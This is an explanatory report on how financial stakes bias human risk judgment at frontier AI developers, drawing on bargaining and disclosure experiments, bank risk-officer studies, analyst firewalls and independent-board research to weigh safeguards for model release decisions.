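# Institutional safeguards against biased risk judgment at AI developers

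## How a stake in the outcome distorts risk judgment, and where an institution can step in

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before it deploys a new model, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and judge how much risk remains. Their judgment informs the release decision, which is whether to deploy the model, inside the company or to the public, or continue training it. Most of the people who judge the risk work for the developer, which gains from a launch, and their pay, careers and plans can depend on what they conclude.

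Banks, airlines, drug companies and navies have faced versions of this problem and built safeguards against it. Some separate the people who measure risk from the people who earn the revenue. Others change how bonuses work, appoint critics, or bring in outsiders. Whether any of these safeguards can help an AI developer depends on how a stake in the outcome affects judgment.

### Motivated reasoning

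Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants, often without noticing. Unlike a liar, a motivated reasoner sincerely believes the mistaken conclusion they report.

A stake in the outcome usually distorts risk judgment through uneven scrutiny. An engineer who hopes to ship a model accepts a reassuring test result, but when a result is alarming, she asks whether the test was set up badly, whether the sample was too small, and whether a real attacker would behave that way. Each of these doubts is reasonable, but because she raises them only about alarming results, she tends to underestimate the risk. Good intentions do little to correct this, because she is already trying to be careful and believes that she is.

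Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their coauthors measured the effect in a series of bargaining experiments. Two participants took opposite sides of a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from a car driver. Both read the same 27 pages of case material and knew that the other side had read them too. Each then predicted what a real judge had awarded on the same material, which was $30,560, and earned a reward for coming close. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a version in which the reward was $1 for a prediction within $5,000. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees added every five minutes. Despite the reward for accuracy, plaintiffs in these experiments predicted awards almost twice as large, on average, as defendants did.

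In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer varied when participants learned their role. Some learned it before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their predictions. The idea was that people find it easier to read evidence in a slanted way than to revise an unslanted estimate they have already made. Babcock and Loewenstein reviewed this and related work in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) and concluded that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information and causes negotiations to fail. It therefore helps an institution to have someone read the evidence before that person has a stake in what it shows.

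More evidence does not reliably correct self-serving judgment. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, found that extra background information about a dispute made negotiators' views of a fair outcome more self-serving. If technical evidence has the same effect, a reader hoping for a favorable conclusion can find more support for it in a long, ambiguous file of test results than in a short one.

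Warning people about the bias doesn't help much either. In *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), participants who heard about the bias expected their opponent to show it but seemed to think themselves immune. A more specific instruction did work. Out of 49 pairs of business students, the researchers asked the members of 23 pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before predicting the award. Among the pairs that made the list, the gap between the two sides' predictions averaged $4,676, and 4% failed to settle. Among the other pairs, the gap averaged $21,783, and 35% failed to settle.

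This result has limitations. The participants were students bargaining for points toward a course grade, and they were told in the instruction that disputants tend to be surprised by the judge, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The gap also measures only how closely the two sides agreed, and they could agree on a wrong number. Still, the contrast between a general warning and a concrete task is striking.

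### Why disclosing the conflict is a weak remedy

The most common response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it, so that the audience can discount what it hears. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argued that disclosure can make advice worse. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the design in full and adds a second experiment.

In the first experiment, 147 undergraduates played adviser or estimator. Advisers examined jars of coins closely and wrote down a suggested value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and for some of them a note under the advice disclosed this incentive. The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers suggested an average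 of $16.48 when their interests matched the estimator's, $20.16 when they had an undisclosed conflict of interest, and $24.16 when the conflict was disclosed.

People tend to undervalue jars of coins, so inflated advice about their value can be close to correct by accident. The second experiment therefore used the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses. It had 261 participants, and each adviser was paired with the same estimator for all four rounds.

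| House-price experiment, advisers paid for high estimates | Conflict hidden | Conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion above own private estimate | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Estimator's discount from the suggestion | $11,216 | $25,609 |
| Estimator's earnings per house | $1.37 | $0.87 |

Estimators discounted the advice after the disclosure, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so they ended up with less money. Cain suggests that advisers exaggerated more both to counteract the discount they expected and because they felt licensed to do so once the audience had been warned.

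In the house experiment, the advisers' private estimates averaged between $200,000 and $204,000 in every condition, so they must have been aware of most of the inflation in their advice. In the lawsuit experiments, by contrast, the predictions themselves were biased even though participants were paid for accuracy. A stake can therefore bias what an assessor reports without changing what the assessor believes, or it can bias the belief itself. A safeguard that catches misreporting, such as comparing a final report with the working notes behind it, may entirely miss a biased belief.

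It is unclear how widely the disclosure result applies. Cain warns against concluding that disclosure generally backfires, and expects it to help experienced people who deal with advisers repeatedly and know how much to discount their advice. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) points out that the advisers in the 2005 study faced no other pressure to be honest. A named safety lead at a large company has a reputation to lose, but very few boards have seen enough frontier models to know how much to discount that person's judgment.

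Adding a second, unbiased adviser seems to work better. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that recipients discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. In a study of laypeople who rely on experts, Robertson (2011) found that the presence of an unbiased adviser mattered more to their performance than any other factor studied.

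### The steps of a release decision

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists five stages of standard risk management: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. For tracing bias, it is more useful to divide a release decision by what people do: they choose tests, interpret the results, estimate the risk, report to their superiors and decide whether to release the model. In practice these steps overlap and repeat, and a developer's safety framework (its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold) may settle parts of them in advance.

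| Step | What a stake can do to it | Safeguards that act there |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | The team leaves out the test most likely to delay the launch | Technical authority: a body that owns safety requirements and whose consent a team needs to depart from them. Red team: people with the task of attacking a system, plan or judgment to find its faults |
| Reading results | Staff explain away bad results and accept good ones | Separate risk staff. Data monitoring committee: outside experts who see a clinical trial's interim results while the sponsor does not |
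| Estimating risk | The estimate drifts toward the figure that permits release | Pre-mortem: an exercise in which a team assumes its plan has failed and explains why. Prediction market: a market in contracts that pay according to a future event, so that prices can serve as probabilities |
| Reporting upward | Caveats and dissent drop out on the way to the top | Internal audit: a company's own checking function, which reports to the board instead of to the managers it checks. Outside audit. Confidential reporting |
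| Deciding | Executives grant themselves an exception | Independent directors. Technical authority |

Pay rules apply to more than one row, because deferral (paying part of a bonus years later, once results are clearer) changes what every person in the chain stands to gain.

A safeguard's position in the chain matters because earlier mistakes carry over into later safeguards. An independent board that receives a summary reporting no problems cannot tell that nobody ran a particular test. Even an excellent red team achieves little if its findings are reduced to a footnote before they reach the people who decide.

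### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model has a true risk of 3% of causing a defined catastrophe within a year, and the company's rule allows release below 1%. An assessor who understates the risk by a factor of five reports 0.6%, so the company releases the model and complies with its own rule. Understating the risk by any factor greater than three would have the same result.

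A pay reform can improve every estimate in the company without changing any decisions. Suppose the company makes less of her pay depend on the launch. If she then understates the risk by a factor of four instead of five, she reports 0.75% and the company still releases the model. If she understates it by only a factor of two, she reports 1.5% and the company stops the release.

Suppose the company replaces her with an outsider who has no stake but only a week with the model. His errors are honest but large. He is equally likely to be four times too high or four times too low, so he reports either 12% or 0.75%, and half the time the company still releases the model. If he had the same access as the staff, so that he was never wrong by more than a factor of two, he would report a figure between 1.5% and 6%, and any figure in that range would stop the release.

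The last option is to keep the assessor and change how her work is checked. A reviewer who checks only her arithmetic will approve her 0.6% estimate. One who doubles it because he knows about her bonus gets 1.2% and stops the release, but an assessor who expects the doubling can understate the risk tenfold and report 0.3%, which doubles to 0.6%. The same thing happened in the house-price experiment. A reviewer who makes his own estimate from the raw results and reports his 3% alongside her 0.6% is harder to get around. Even a board that averages the two figures gets 1.8% and holds the model back.

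### Independence has five parts

The outsider with a week's access was independent in one sense but could not make a useful assessment. Independence here means an assessor's freedom from the party being assessed in five respects, and an arrangement can be strong in some and weak in others.

- Appointment: who picks the assessor, and whether the company can shop around for a lenient one.
- Pay: who pays, and whether the amount, or the next contract, depends on the findings.
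- Tenure: whether the company can dismiss the assessor, or let the engagement lapse, after an unwelcome report.
- Access: which models, records and staff the assessor can examine, and for how long.
- Publication: who decides what the board, the regulator and the public get to read.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose measures on most of these for outside auditors of AI developers. They want standard terms of engagement to prevent shopping for favourable auditors, new payment models to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and cooling-off periods for people who move between the two in either direction. They also want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the audit's scope. Another proposal is mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, which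 on the evidence above is probably the weakest measure if used alone. They say that audits currently run on bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment under these contracts. Several of the coauthors work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits.

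Auditors who satisfy formal independence rules can still unconsciously favor a client, and an assessor with no financial tie to a company may share its hopes for the technology.

### Telling whether a safeguard worked

A safeguard can make estimates more accurate, change decisions, or improve outcomes, but success on one count does not guarantee the others. In the lawsuit experiment, listing weaknesses brought predictions closer together, led more pairs to settle, and cut the average legal bill from $27,308 to $13,478. These results are encouraging on all three counts, although closer predictions are not necessarily more accurate. In the house-price experiment, disclosure changed what recipients did but left them worse off.

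Stopped or delayed releases do not prove that a safeguard works, because an assessor can become more cautious without becoming more accurate. An assessor who fears blame might multiply every risk by five. She would report 15% for the 3% model, and the company would rightly hold it back, though her estimate would be off by the same factor as the 0.6% estimate. For a second model with a true risk of 0.5%, she would report 2.5%, and the company would hold that back too, losing whatever good it would have done. Her reports err in the safer direction, which may be worth something when the harm is irreversible, but they do not help a board tell the two models apart.

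Tightening the rule has a similar problem, because a stricter limit falls hardest on people who report honestly. A limit of 0.4% would block the original assessor's report of 0.6%, but it would also block an honest report of 0.5% on the second model. A model with a true risk of 1.5% would pass if its assessor understated the risk by a factor of five and reported 0.3%.

Accuracy is also hard to observe for rare events. If the company releases the 3% model and a year passes without catastrophe, the odds should shift toward the reported figure by a factor of only about 1.02, because such a year was 97% likely at the true risk and 99.4% likely at the reported one. The company may still feel vindicated. Assessors can build a track record faster on questions that resolve within weeks, such as whether a model will pass a given test, but skill at those may not carry over to catastrophic risks, which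 matter most.

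## Separating risk officers and analysts from revenue

In the hypothetical release decision above, the assessor who reported 0.6% had a stake in the launch she was assessing. Banks try to avoid this by having a separate department, with its own chief, assess risk. They usually use the "three lines of defence" model, in which business units own risks, a risk function checks the units, and internal audit checks both.

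### Who owns a risk and who checks it

The first line consists of the people whose work creates the risk, such as a bank's traders and lending officers. They own the risk, meaning they decide whether to take it, manage it from day to day and answer for any loss. Risk and compliance staff form the second line. They measure risks, set limits and challenge the first line's figures. In a large bank they usually work under a chief risk officer, an executive responsible for risk across the company. Internal audit, the third line, checks that the traders keep to the limits and that the risk staff do their checking properly.

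Suppose a trader wants to double a position in mortgage securities, which would break her desk's limit. Her desk estimates how much the bank could lose. The risk department makes its own estimate, and the desk must then either shrink the planned position or ask for an exception. Some months later, internal audit reviews a sample of exceptions, checking who approved each one and on what evidence. It also tests whether the risk department's model was sound and reports its findings to the board.

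Banks that divide the work this way can still differ in who has the final say. The chief risk officer may be able to refuse the exception, or he may only advise an executive with a revenue target, who then decides. Even a refusal may be overturned if the trader's boss can appeal to the chief executive and the risk officer cannot reach the board. Internal audit has no veto over the trade, because an auditor who approved trades would later be auditing her own decisions. *New lines*, from the Chartered IIA, a British body for internal auditors, states the strict principle that nobody can be independent of management while also taking on management's responsibilities. If auditors do any first- or second-line work, someone else has to check it.

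Each line in the original model reported to senior management, according to Compliance Week's *IIA’s ‘Three Lines of Defense’ updated to stress collaboration*. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020) then revised the model and dropped "defence" from its name, reasoning that decisions about risk are also about seizing opportunities. The revised version treats the first and second lines as roles within management and reserves independent assurance for the third. *What the new three lines model means for internal audit*, by the accounting firm Grant Thornton, says the blurring of the first two lines is intentional and lets more kinds of organisation use the model.

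This blurring can make motivated reasoning more likely. Risk staff who work closely with a business team may come to share its hopes, and they may answer to the same executives. The second line's ability to resist these pressures depends mainly on the risk officer's standing and on who can overrule the officer, neither of which the three lines model specifies.

### Stronger risk officers and smaller losses

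*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) provides the most detailed evidence on risk officers' standing within a firm. It studied 72 listed American bank holding companies (companies that own banks), which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Traders and executives can earn bonuses by taking risks that pay a little in most years and lose a great deal in a bad one. One hypothesis was that a strong risk officer might restrain them. The other was that banks appoint risk officers to satisfy bank supervisors and leave the power with the trading desks.

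To measure strength, the researchers read annual reports and other filings for 1994 to 2009 and recorded six things about each company:

- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- the risk officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's total pay;
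- whether the board committee overseeing risk had an independent director with experience in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than average.

They combined the six features into a single risk management index by taking the first principal component, a weighted sum with weights calculated from the data to capture as much of the variation in all six as possible. The researchers therefore did not have to decide for themselves which feature mattered most.

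The index is based on risk officers' rank and pay, and it does not record whether they ever stopped a trade. Some of the pay figures are also guesses, because companies had to disclose pay only for their five top earners. The researchers assumed that any other risk officer earned slightly less than the fifth. Companies had a risk officer in about 81% of the yearly observations, but they had one among their top five earners in only about 21%.

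The researchers' outcome measure was tail risk, defined as a company's average share-price loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The average across the sample was 4.7%. Companies that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to assets and better share returns. A company one standard deviation higher on the index had tail risk about 10.6% lower. Ellul and Yerramilli caution against relying on the size of these effects, because simple comparisons between companies don't account for many of the differences between them.

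It is less clear how companies with stronger risk controls avoided losses. Ellul and Yerramilli's 2010 draft of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* supported the most obvious explanation, reporting that these companies held fewer of the privately issued mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis and traded fewer derivatives. The later version still supported the finding on losses, but the link with mortgage securities was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the largest companies holding disproportionately many of them. The link with derivatives trading was not significant either.

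Outside the crisis, companies with higher scores did not earn better share returns. This helps explain why a board might let its risk function weaken. Shareholders see little benefit from a strong one in good years, when the bank is building up the positions that will later hurt it.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

The index also leaves out the risk officer's reporting line. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined reporting lines in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, using 2006 data on 372 North American banks and their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. Having a chief risk officer on the executive board made no detectable difference to those returns.

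The risk officer's reporting line did seem to matter. Among 85 larger banks with detailed disclosures, the average share return over the 18 months was −26%. After adjusting for size, capital and other characteristics, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did about 24 percentage points better than the comparison group, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse. Aebi and colleagues argue that a chief executive pursuing growth and a risk officer trying to contain risk have conflicting interests, so risk gets too little attention when the risk officer reports to the chief executive.

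These differences are very large, but they come from very few banks. Seven risk officers reported to the board and six to the chief executive. In a group of six, one bank doing 60 points worse lowers the average by 10 points.

The comparison group is also a problem, because by the paper's percentages about 52 of its 72 banks had no risk officer on the executive board. The figures therefore roughly imply that having a risk officer who reports to the chief executive is worse than having no senior risk officer. A conflict of interest could explain why reporting to the chief executive is worse than reporting to the board, but it does not explain this result, so something else about those six banks probably contributed. Sabato worked in risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland, and the paper's recommendation that risk officers have the same rank as chief executives would raise the standing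 of his own profession.

### Whether cautious banks choose strong risk officers

A cautious bank may appoint a powerful risk officer and also take fewer risks, in which case the officer gets credit for the bank's existing caution. Conversely, a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a powerful risk officer to manage them, which would make such officers look less useful than they are.

Ellul and Yerramilli used Russia's 1998 financial crisis to tell these possibilities apart. If banks match their controls to their risks, those that lost most in the crisis should have strengthened their controls most afterwards. Instead, they had lower index scores than other banks from 1999 to 2009, and their scores rose no faster. This looks more like a lasting difference in culture, with some banks more careful than others about both risks and controls.

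Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of any culture that does not change. From 1995 to 2010, a rise of one standard deviation in a bank's index was associated with a 13.2% fall in its tail risk the following year. For an average bank, that would cut the typical loss on its worst days from 4.7% to about 4.1%. The risk officer's standing therefore seems to have a modest effect that a fixed culture does not explain.

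This method cannot correct for changes in a bank's attitude to risk. After a scare, a board may cut the bank's risks and promote its risk officer at the same time, and the promotion would then look like the cause of the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further statistical tests and concluded that such changes could not account for the whole result, but conceded that the two explanations are very difficult to separate. Aebi and colleagues faced the same problem and could find no valid way to correct for it.

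A cleaner test would use banks that were required to appoint risk officers. The US Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July 2010 after the financial crisis, required listed bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer, and those with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee of the board. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 companies from 2005 to 2015.

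The researchers first studied companies that the law covered but that did not yet comply when it passed. They compared the change in these companies' risk with the change at companies that already complied. Risk fell after the law passed, but new risk officers and committees did not account for the fall, and there was weak evidence that appointing a risk officer raised risk. The researchers then compared companies just above each size threshold with companies just below it, which should be similar except for the legal duty. Again, neither the officer nor the committee made a difference to risk.

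This study has the strongest design of the three and deserves the most weight on whether creating the post reduces risk. It does not test whether a powerful risk officer reduces risk. The law required the officer to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, but the researchers could not tell from company filings whether that happened. They counted a company as having a risk officer if an executive's title contained the word "risk". Balasubramanyan and colleagues regard their result as compatible with Ellul and Yerramilli's and suggest that other aspects of risk management may matter more than the post itself.

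Giving someone the title of chief risk officer could even do harm. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, found that banks took on more risk after hiring a chief risk officer, judging by their use of derivatives between 1995 and 2010. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to behave less responsibly afterwards. Cain suggested a similar explanation for the behavior of the advisers he studied.

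### Risk departments that did not stop the losses

By 2008 every company in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a chief risk officer or someone they counted as one, but many still lost heavily. That year the Senior Supervisors Group, made up of bank supervisors from France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, reported on what had gone wrong at the largest institutions. Ellul and Yerramilli summarise the group's findings.

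One error concerned collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by a pool of debts and divided into slices. Investors in the top slice, called super-senior, get paid first, and rating agencies gave many of these slices their highest grade, Aaa. Some institutions then assumed that the slices would be as stable as Aaa corporate bonds, which had a long record of small price movements. The slices were too new to have such a record. Several institutions also bought corporate bonds together with insurance against default and entered the pair in their books as carrying no net risk, because they assumed the two prices would keep moving together.

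An internal reviewer could have confirmed every calculation in these cases and still missed the danger, which lay in the choice of historical data. The supervisors criticised the weaker institutions for relying on outside ratings and backward-looking measures, and for failing to run stress tests, which estimate how much a bank would lose under conditions that have not yet occurred. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, added that senior managers at some firms did not know how exposed they were to American subprime mortgages, because part of the exposure was in off-balance-sheet vehicles or in claims on other exposed firms.

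The supervisors judged that the institutions that came through the crisis better had strong, independent risk functions, and that their senior managers and business units talked frankly about how much risk to take. Institutions with strong risk functions began to act as early as 2006, when they could still sell mortgage securities easily and hedge cheaply. However, the supervisors were judging with hindsight, when a firm that has survived a crisis tends to look well run, and they were explaining losses at firms they supervised.

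Scholars disagree about which failure was more common. Some argue that traders and executives took the risks knowingly and risk managers could not restrain them. Others argue that hardly anyone in the bank saw the risk, because everyone was extrapolating from a calm past. The two failures need different remedies, because a veto helps a risk officer who has seen the danger and lost the argument, but not one who has accepted the traders' data.

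### A firewall between analysts and bankers

Investment banks employ research analysts, who advise investors on which shares to buy or sell. The same banks earn fees by advising companies on share issues and mergers, so a bank could lose a client if its analyst criticised that company's shares. *Analysts’ Advice on IPOs and Regulations* (Boissin, Madureira and Singh, 2023) found that before regulators intervened, analysts in both the United States and the European Union gave more optimistic recommendations on newly listed companies when their employer had helped manage the listing.

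American regulators tried to separate research analysts from investment banking revenue while leaving them on the banks' payroll. Hedge Fund Alpha's *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* outlines the Global Research Analyst Settlement, which was finalised on April 28, 2003 and bound ten of the largest investment banks, and later twelve. Regulators alleged that pressure to win banking business had tainted the banks' research from about mid-1999 to mid-2001, and the settlement aimed to sever the links between their research and investment banking divisions. Madureira's (2004) *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations* explains that new rules from the two self-regulatory bodies, NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, covered all brokerage houses.

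Recommendations changed in the direction regulators wanted. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic recommendations became less frequent and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more frequent. This is consistent with a real reduction in the conflict of interest, since a "buy" rating is more informative to investors when analysts give it less freely.

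The firewall may not explain all of the change. The reforms followed the collapse of the late-1990s stock market bubble, when analysts had good reasons to be gloomier and were under close public scrutiny. Because the new rules covered every brokerage house, there were no unaffected American firms to compare with. Many firms also replaced a five-tier rating scale with a three-tier one, which may account for part of the change. An earlier version of the study, Wang and Kadan's *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, concluded that the rules had "partially achieved" their goal.

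After the settlement, some of the old pattern reappeared when analysts began to mark their favourite shares as "top picks", a grade above an ordinary "buy". *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* found that top picks were more likely to be investment banking clients. They were still better investments on average than ordinary buys, so the label was informative despite some favouritism. Bad top picks were more likely to serve the bank's strategic aims, and institutional investors could identify them but retail investors could not. Brokerages also still funded research partly from trading commissions, which give analysts a reason to publish whatever will prompt a trade. Wu, Wilson and Wu note that regulators have since relaxed some of the settlement's provisions.

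How much harm the original bias did is open to dispute. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) confirmed that banking conflicts made recommendations too optimistic, especially during the bubble. But share prices and trading volumes responded as if investors knew about the conflicts and discounted the advice correctly, and a share's performance over the following year was unrelated to the size of the analyst's conflict. Cain's student estimators, by contrast, discounted conflicted advice too little. The stock market pools the judgment of many professionals who see thousands of recommendations a year and soon learn how each one turned out. A board that hears from one risk department about a rare danger has none of those advantages, so a firewall would probably help the board more than it helped the market.

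### What makes a risk function more than nominal

There is fairly good evidence that the title of risk officer is not enough by itself, because Dodd-Frank forced companies to create the post and their risk did not fall as a result. The evidence for giving risk officers higher rank and relative pay is moderate. Both are associated with smaller losses even when researchers compare a bank with its own past, though they may partly reflect a board that had already decided to listen. Direct access to the board makes sense in principle, since the risk officer can appeal to it when the chief executive disagrees, but the statistical evidence for it comes from just 13 banks.

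The supervisors' findings suggest that it matters whether risk staff make their own estimates from their own data, which none of the statistical studies measured. Even a senior risk officer who starts from the trading desk's figures, or from a rating the desk also relies on, inherits any errors in them.

No one measured vetoes either, although they are the most direct power a risk officer can have. It probably helps if the board sets the limit before anyone proposes a particular trade, because whoever wants to exceed it then has to justify breaking a rule. *Risk governance* offers indirect support, finding that American bank holding companies performed significantly better when they adopted risk appetite practices, in which the board states how much risk the company will accept. This is another association, and well-run companies may be quicker to adopt such practices.

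A risk officer's standing in the company matters most when risks are hard to measure. The economist René Stulz, whom Ellul and Yerramilli cite, observed that once risk management moves beyond established quantitative models, it is easily drawn into a company's internal politics. Without a trusted model, a risk officer has only his judgment to set against that of a colleague whose bonus depends on the answer, and the outcome depends on which of them the company is used to obeying. Estimates of catastrophic risk from a new AI model mostly rest on this kind of judgment.

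## Independent directors and board safety committees

A risk officer who can appeal to the board gains little if the board always sides with the chief executive. Stock exchanges and legislators have tried to prevent this by requiring boards to include independent directors, who do not work for the company and have no other significant tie to it.

The main American rules on independent directors come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after a run of accounting scandals, and the stock exchange rules that followed it. According to a 2007 draft of *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* by Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, the Act requires that no member of a board's audit committee take consulting or advisory fees from the company. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq then required most of the board to be independent. Their definition of independence excluded, among others,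 anyone the company had employed in the previous three years and that person's close relatives. The draft reports that the share of companies with an independent majority rose from about 76% in 2000 to 94% in 2005.

These rules cover pay and business ties but do not rule out friendships. Wintoki and Xi (2019), in *Friendly directors and the cost of regulatory compliance*, found that after the Act some companies replaced insiders with outsiders who had social or professional connections to the chief executive. Other companies kept the same directors and reclassified them as independent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (2017) treats such reclassifications as partly cosmetic and notes that a chief executive can find ways to soften a change he opposes.

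### What a committee can and cannot see

Boards usually hand detailed oversight to committees of a few directors. A committee can typically summon executives, demand documents and hire its own advisers, but it meets only a few times a year and gets most of its information from papers that management prepares.

A safety committee that received the 0.6% estimate from the earlier example could ask for a list of the tests that staff proposed and then dropped, or speak to the engineers without their manager present. To do either, the committee needs a member who knows enough about testing to think of it and has the time to do it.

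Duchin and colleagues' draft presents a simple model of this trade-off. Insiders know the company but gain personally from some decisions that harm it. Outsiders have less to gain from those decisions but must spend effort to learn about the company. Let C be the cost to an outsider of becoming informed, and let Δ(C) be the company's value under an outsider-controlled board minus its value under an insider-controlled one. Δ falls as C rises and reaches zero at some critical cost C*, above which the company does better with insiders in control.

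Suppose the chief executive chooses the board and gets a private benefit α from keeping insiders in control. He accepts outsiders only if Δ(C) is greater than α, so some companies that would do better with outsiders don't get them. A law that forces outsiders onto every board helps those companies but hurts the ones where C is above C*.

### A forced change in who sits on the board

The effect of independent directors is hard to test by comparing companies, because companies choose their own boards. A company in trouble may add outside directors, which makes them look harmful. Sarbanes-Oxley allowed a better comparison because it forced some companies to change their boards and left alone those that already complied.

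The draft covered 2,897 companies, of which 36% did not meet the audit-committee rule in 2000. Those companies then raised outsiders' share of board seats by about 11 percentage points more than the other companies did. The researchers used only this forced part of the change to estimate the effect on performance between 2000 and 2005. They measured the cost of information by how many stock analysts followed a company, how inaccurate the analysts' profit forecasts were, and how much the forecasts differed from one another.

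On average, adding outsiders had no clear effect. But a ten-point rise in the outsiders' share was associated with a return on assets 2.9 percentage points higher where information was easy to obtain, and 3.9 points lower where it was hard to obtain. The published version of *When are outside directors effective?* (2010) reports the same pattern and adds that companies choose their directors as if they understood it.

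The draft's estimates are suspiciously large. The average board had ten members, so ten points is one seat. The draft estimated that one seat could cut market value relative to assets by 31% at companies where information was hard to get, which is hard to believe.

Atanasov and Black (2021) re-examined the study in *The Trouble with Instruments* and found further reasons for doubt. Companies already complying in 2000 differed from the others in ways that matter for performance. When Atanasov and Black compared only similar companies, having been out of compliance no longer predicted a significant change in board membership, which the method depends on. The original researchers replied to an earlier version of this critique in a note listed in Matsusaka's *Corporate Finance, Governance, and Organization*. They accept two of its three concerns, which they say do not affect the substance, but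 dispute which characteristics should be used to match companies. They argue that theory should guide that choice, and that adding controls without a theory can hide a real effect.

Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2023), in *How important is corporate governance?*, used the same data to test whether knowing that a company had been forced to change helped a machine-learning model predict its later performance. They found no evidence that it did on any of the three performance measures. The method can pick up effects that run in opposite directions at different companies, so it should have detected a strong effect even if the direction varied.

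The idea that outside directors need information is close to common sense, and none of this work contradicts it. Researchers have not settled how large the effect is or whether it shows up in company results at all.

Wintoki and Xi found that companies were most likely to appoint friends of the chief executive as directors where outsiders found the business hard to monitor, as at small and young firms. If those were also the companies that adding outsiders seemed to hurt in the original study, the new directors may have failed partly because they were less independent than the label implied.

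### Independent boards in the financial crisis

Banks and insurers are a closer comparison for an AI developer than the average listed company is, because their failures also harm outsiders. Erkens, Hung and Matos (2012), in *Corporate governance in the 2007–2008 financial crisis*, studied 296 financial firms in 30 countries, each with more than $10 billion in assets. They compared each board's make-up in December 2006 with the firm's share return from January 2007 to September 2008.

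Firms with ten percentage points more independent directors on their boards had returns about four percentage points lower, after adjusting for size, debt, industry, country and other characteristics. The average return was −29%.

Erkens and colleagues tested whether independent directors had encouraged risk-taking on behalf of shareholders and found no sign of it. Firms whose boards were more independent did not have a significantly higher estimated chance of default at the end of 2006, or significantly more volatile shares in the three years before.

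The difference arose during the crisis itself. Independent boards raised more new capital by selling shares, which makes a firm safer but is expensive for existing shareholders when prices are low. In the days around such an announcement, the firm's shares fell by about 2.3% relative to the market while the cost of insuring its debt against default also fell, so existing shareholders were in effect paying to protect the firm's lenders. Without the 57 firms that had raised capital, the link between independence and poor returns was about a quarter as large and no longer statistically significant.

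A board that improves safety at shareholders' expense will look bad in a study that measures only share returns. There is weak evidence that firms that raised more capital were somewhat less likely to disappear from the stock exchange during the crisis, but they did no better in the longer run. Firms with independent boards also took larger write-downs, which are formal admissions that assets have lost value. Erkens and colleagues point out that these firms may have held worse assets, or their directors may have made management admit losses sooner. Earlier admission of losses would be a success for a board meant to correct wishful judgment.

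The study counted every director who was not a full-time employee as independent. This loose definition would include former executives and paid consultants.

### Expert directors and risk committees

The evidence from banking is discouraging for the idea that boards lacking information would do better with directors who understand the business. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis. These banks performed slightly better in those years and considerably worse once the crisis came. The paper reports that powerful chief executives picking compliant experts did not explain the result.

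*Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), an earlier version covering 2001 to 2008, found the opposite for independence by itself, with a higher share of independent directors associated with lower stock market measures of risk.

*Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015), a smaller study of 200 German cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009, found a similar problem with expertise. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk but performed no better. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence among entrepreneurs on the boards.

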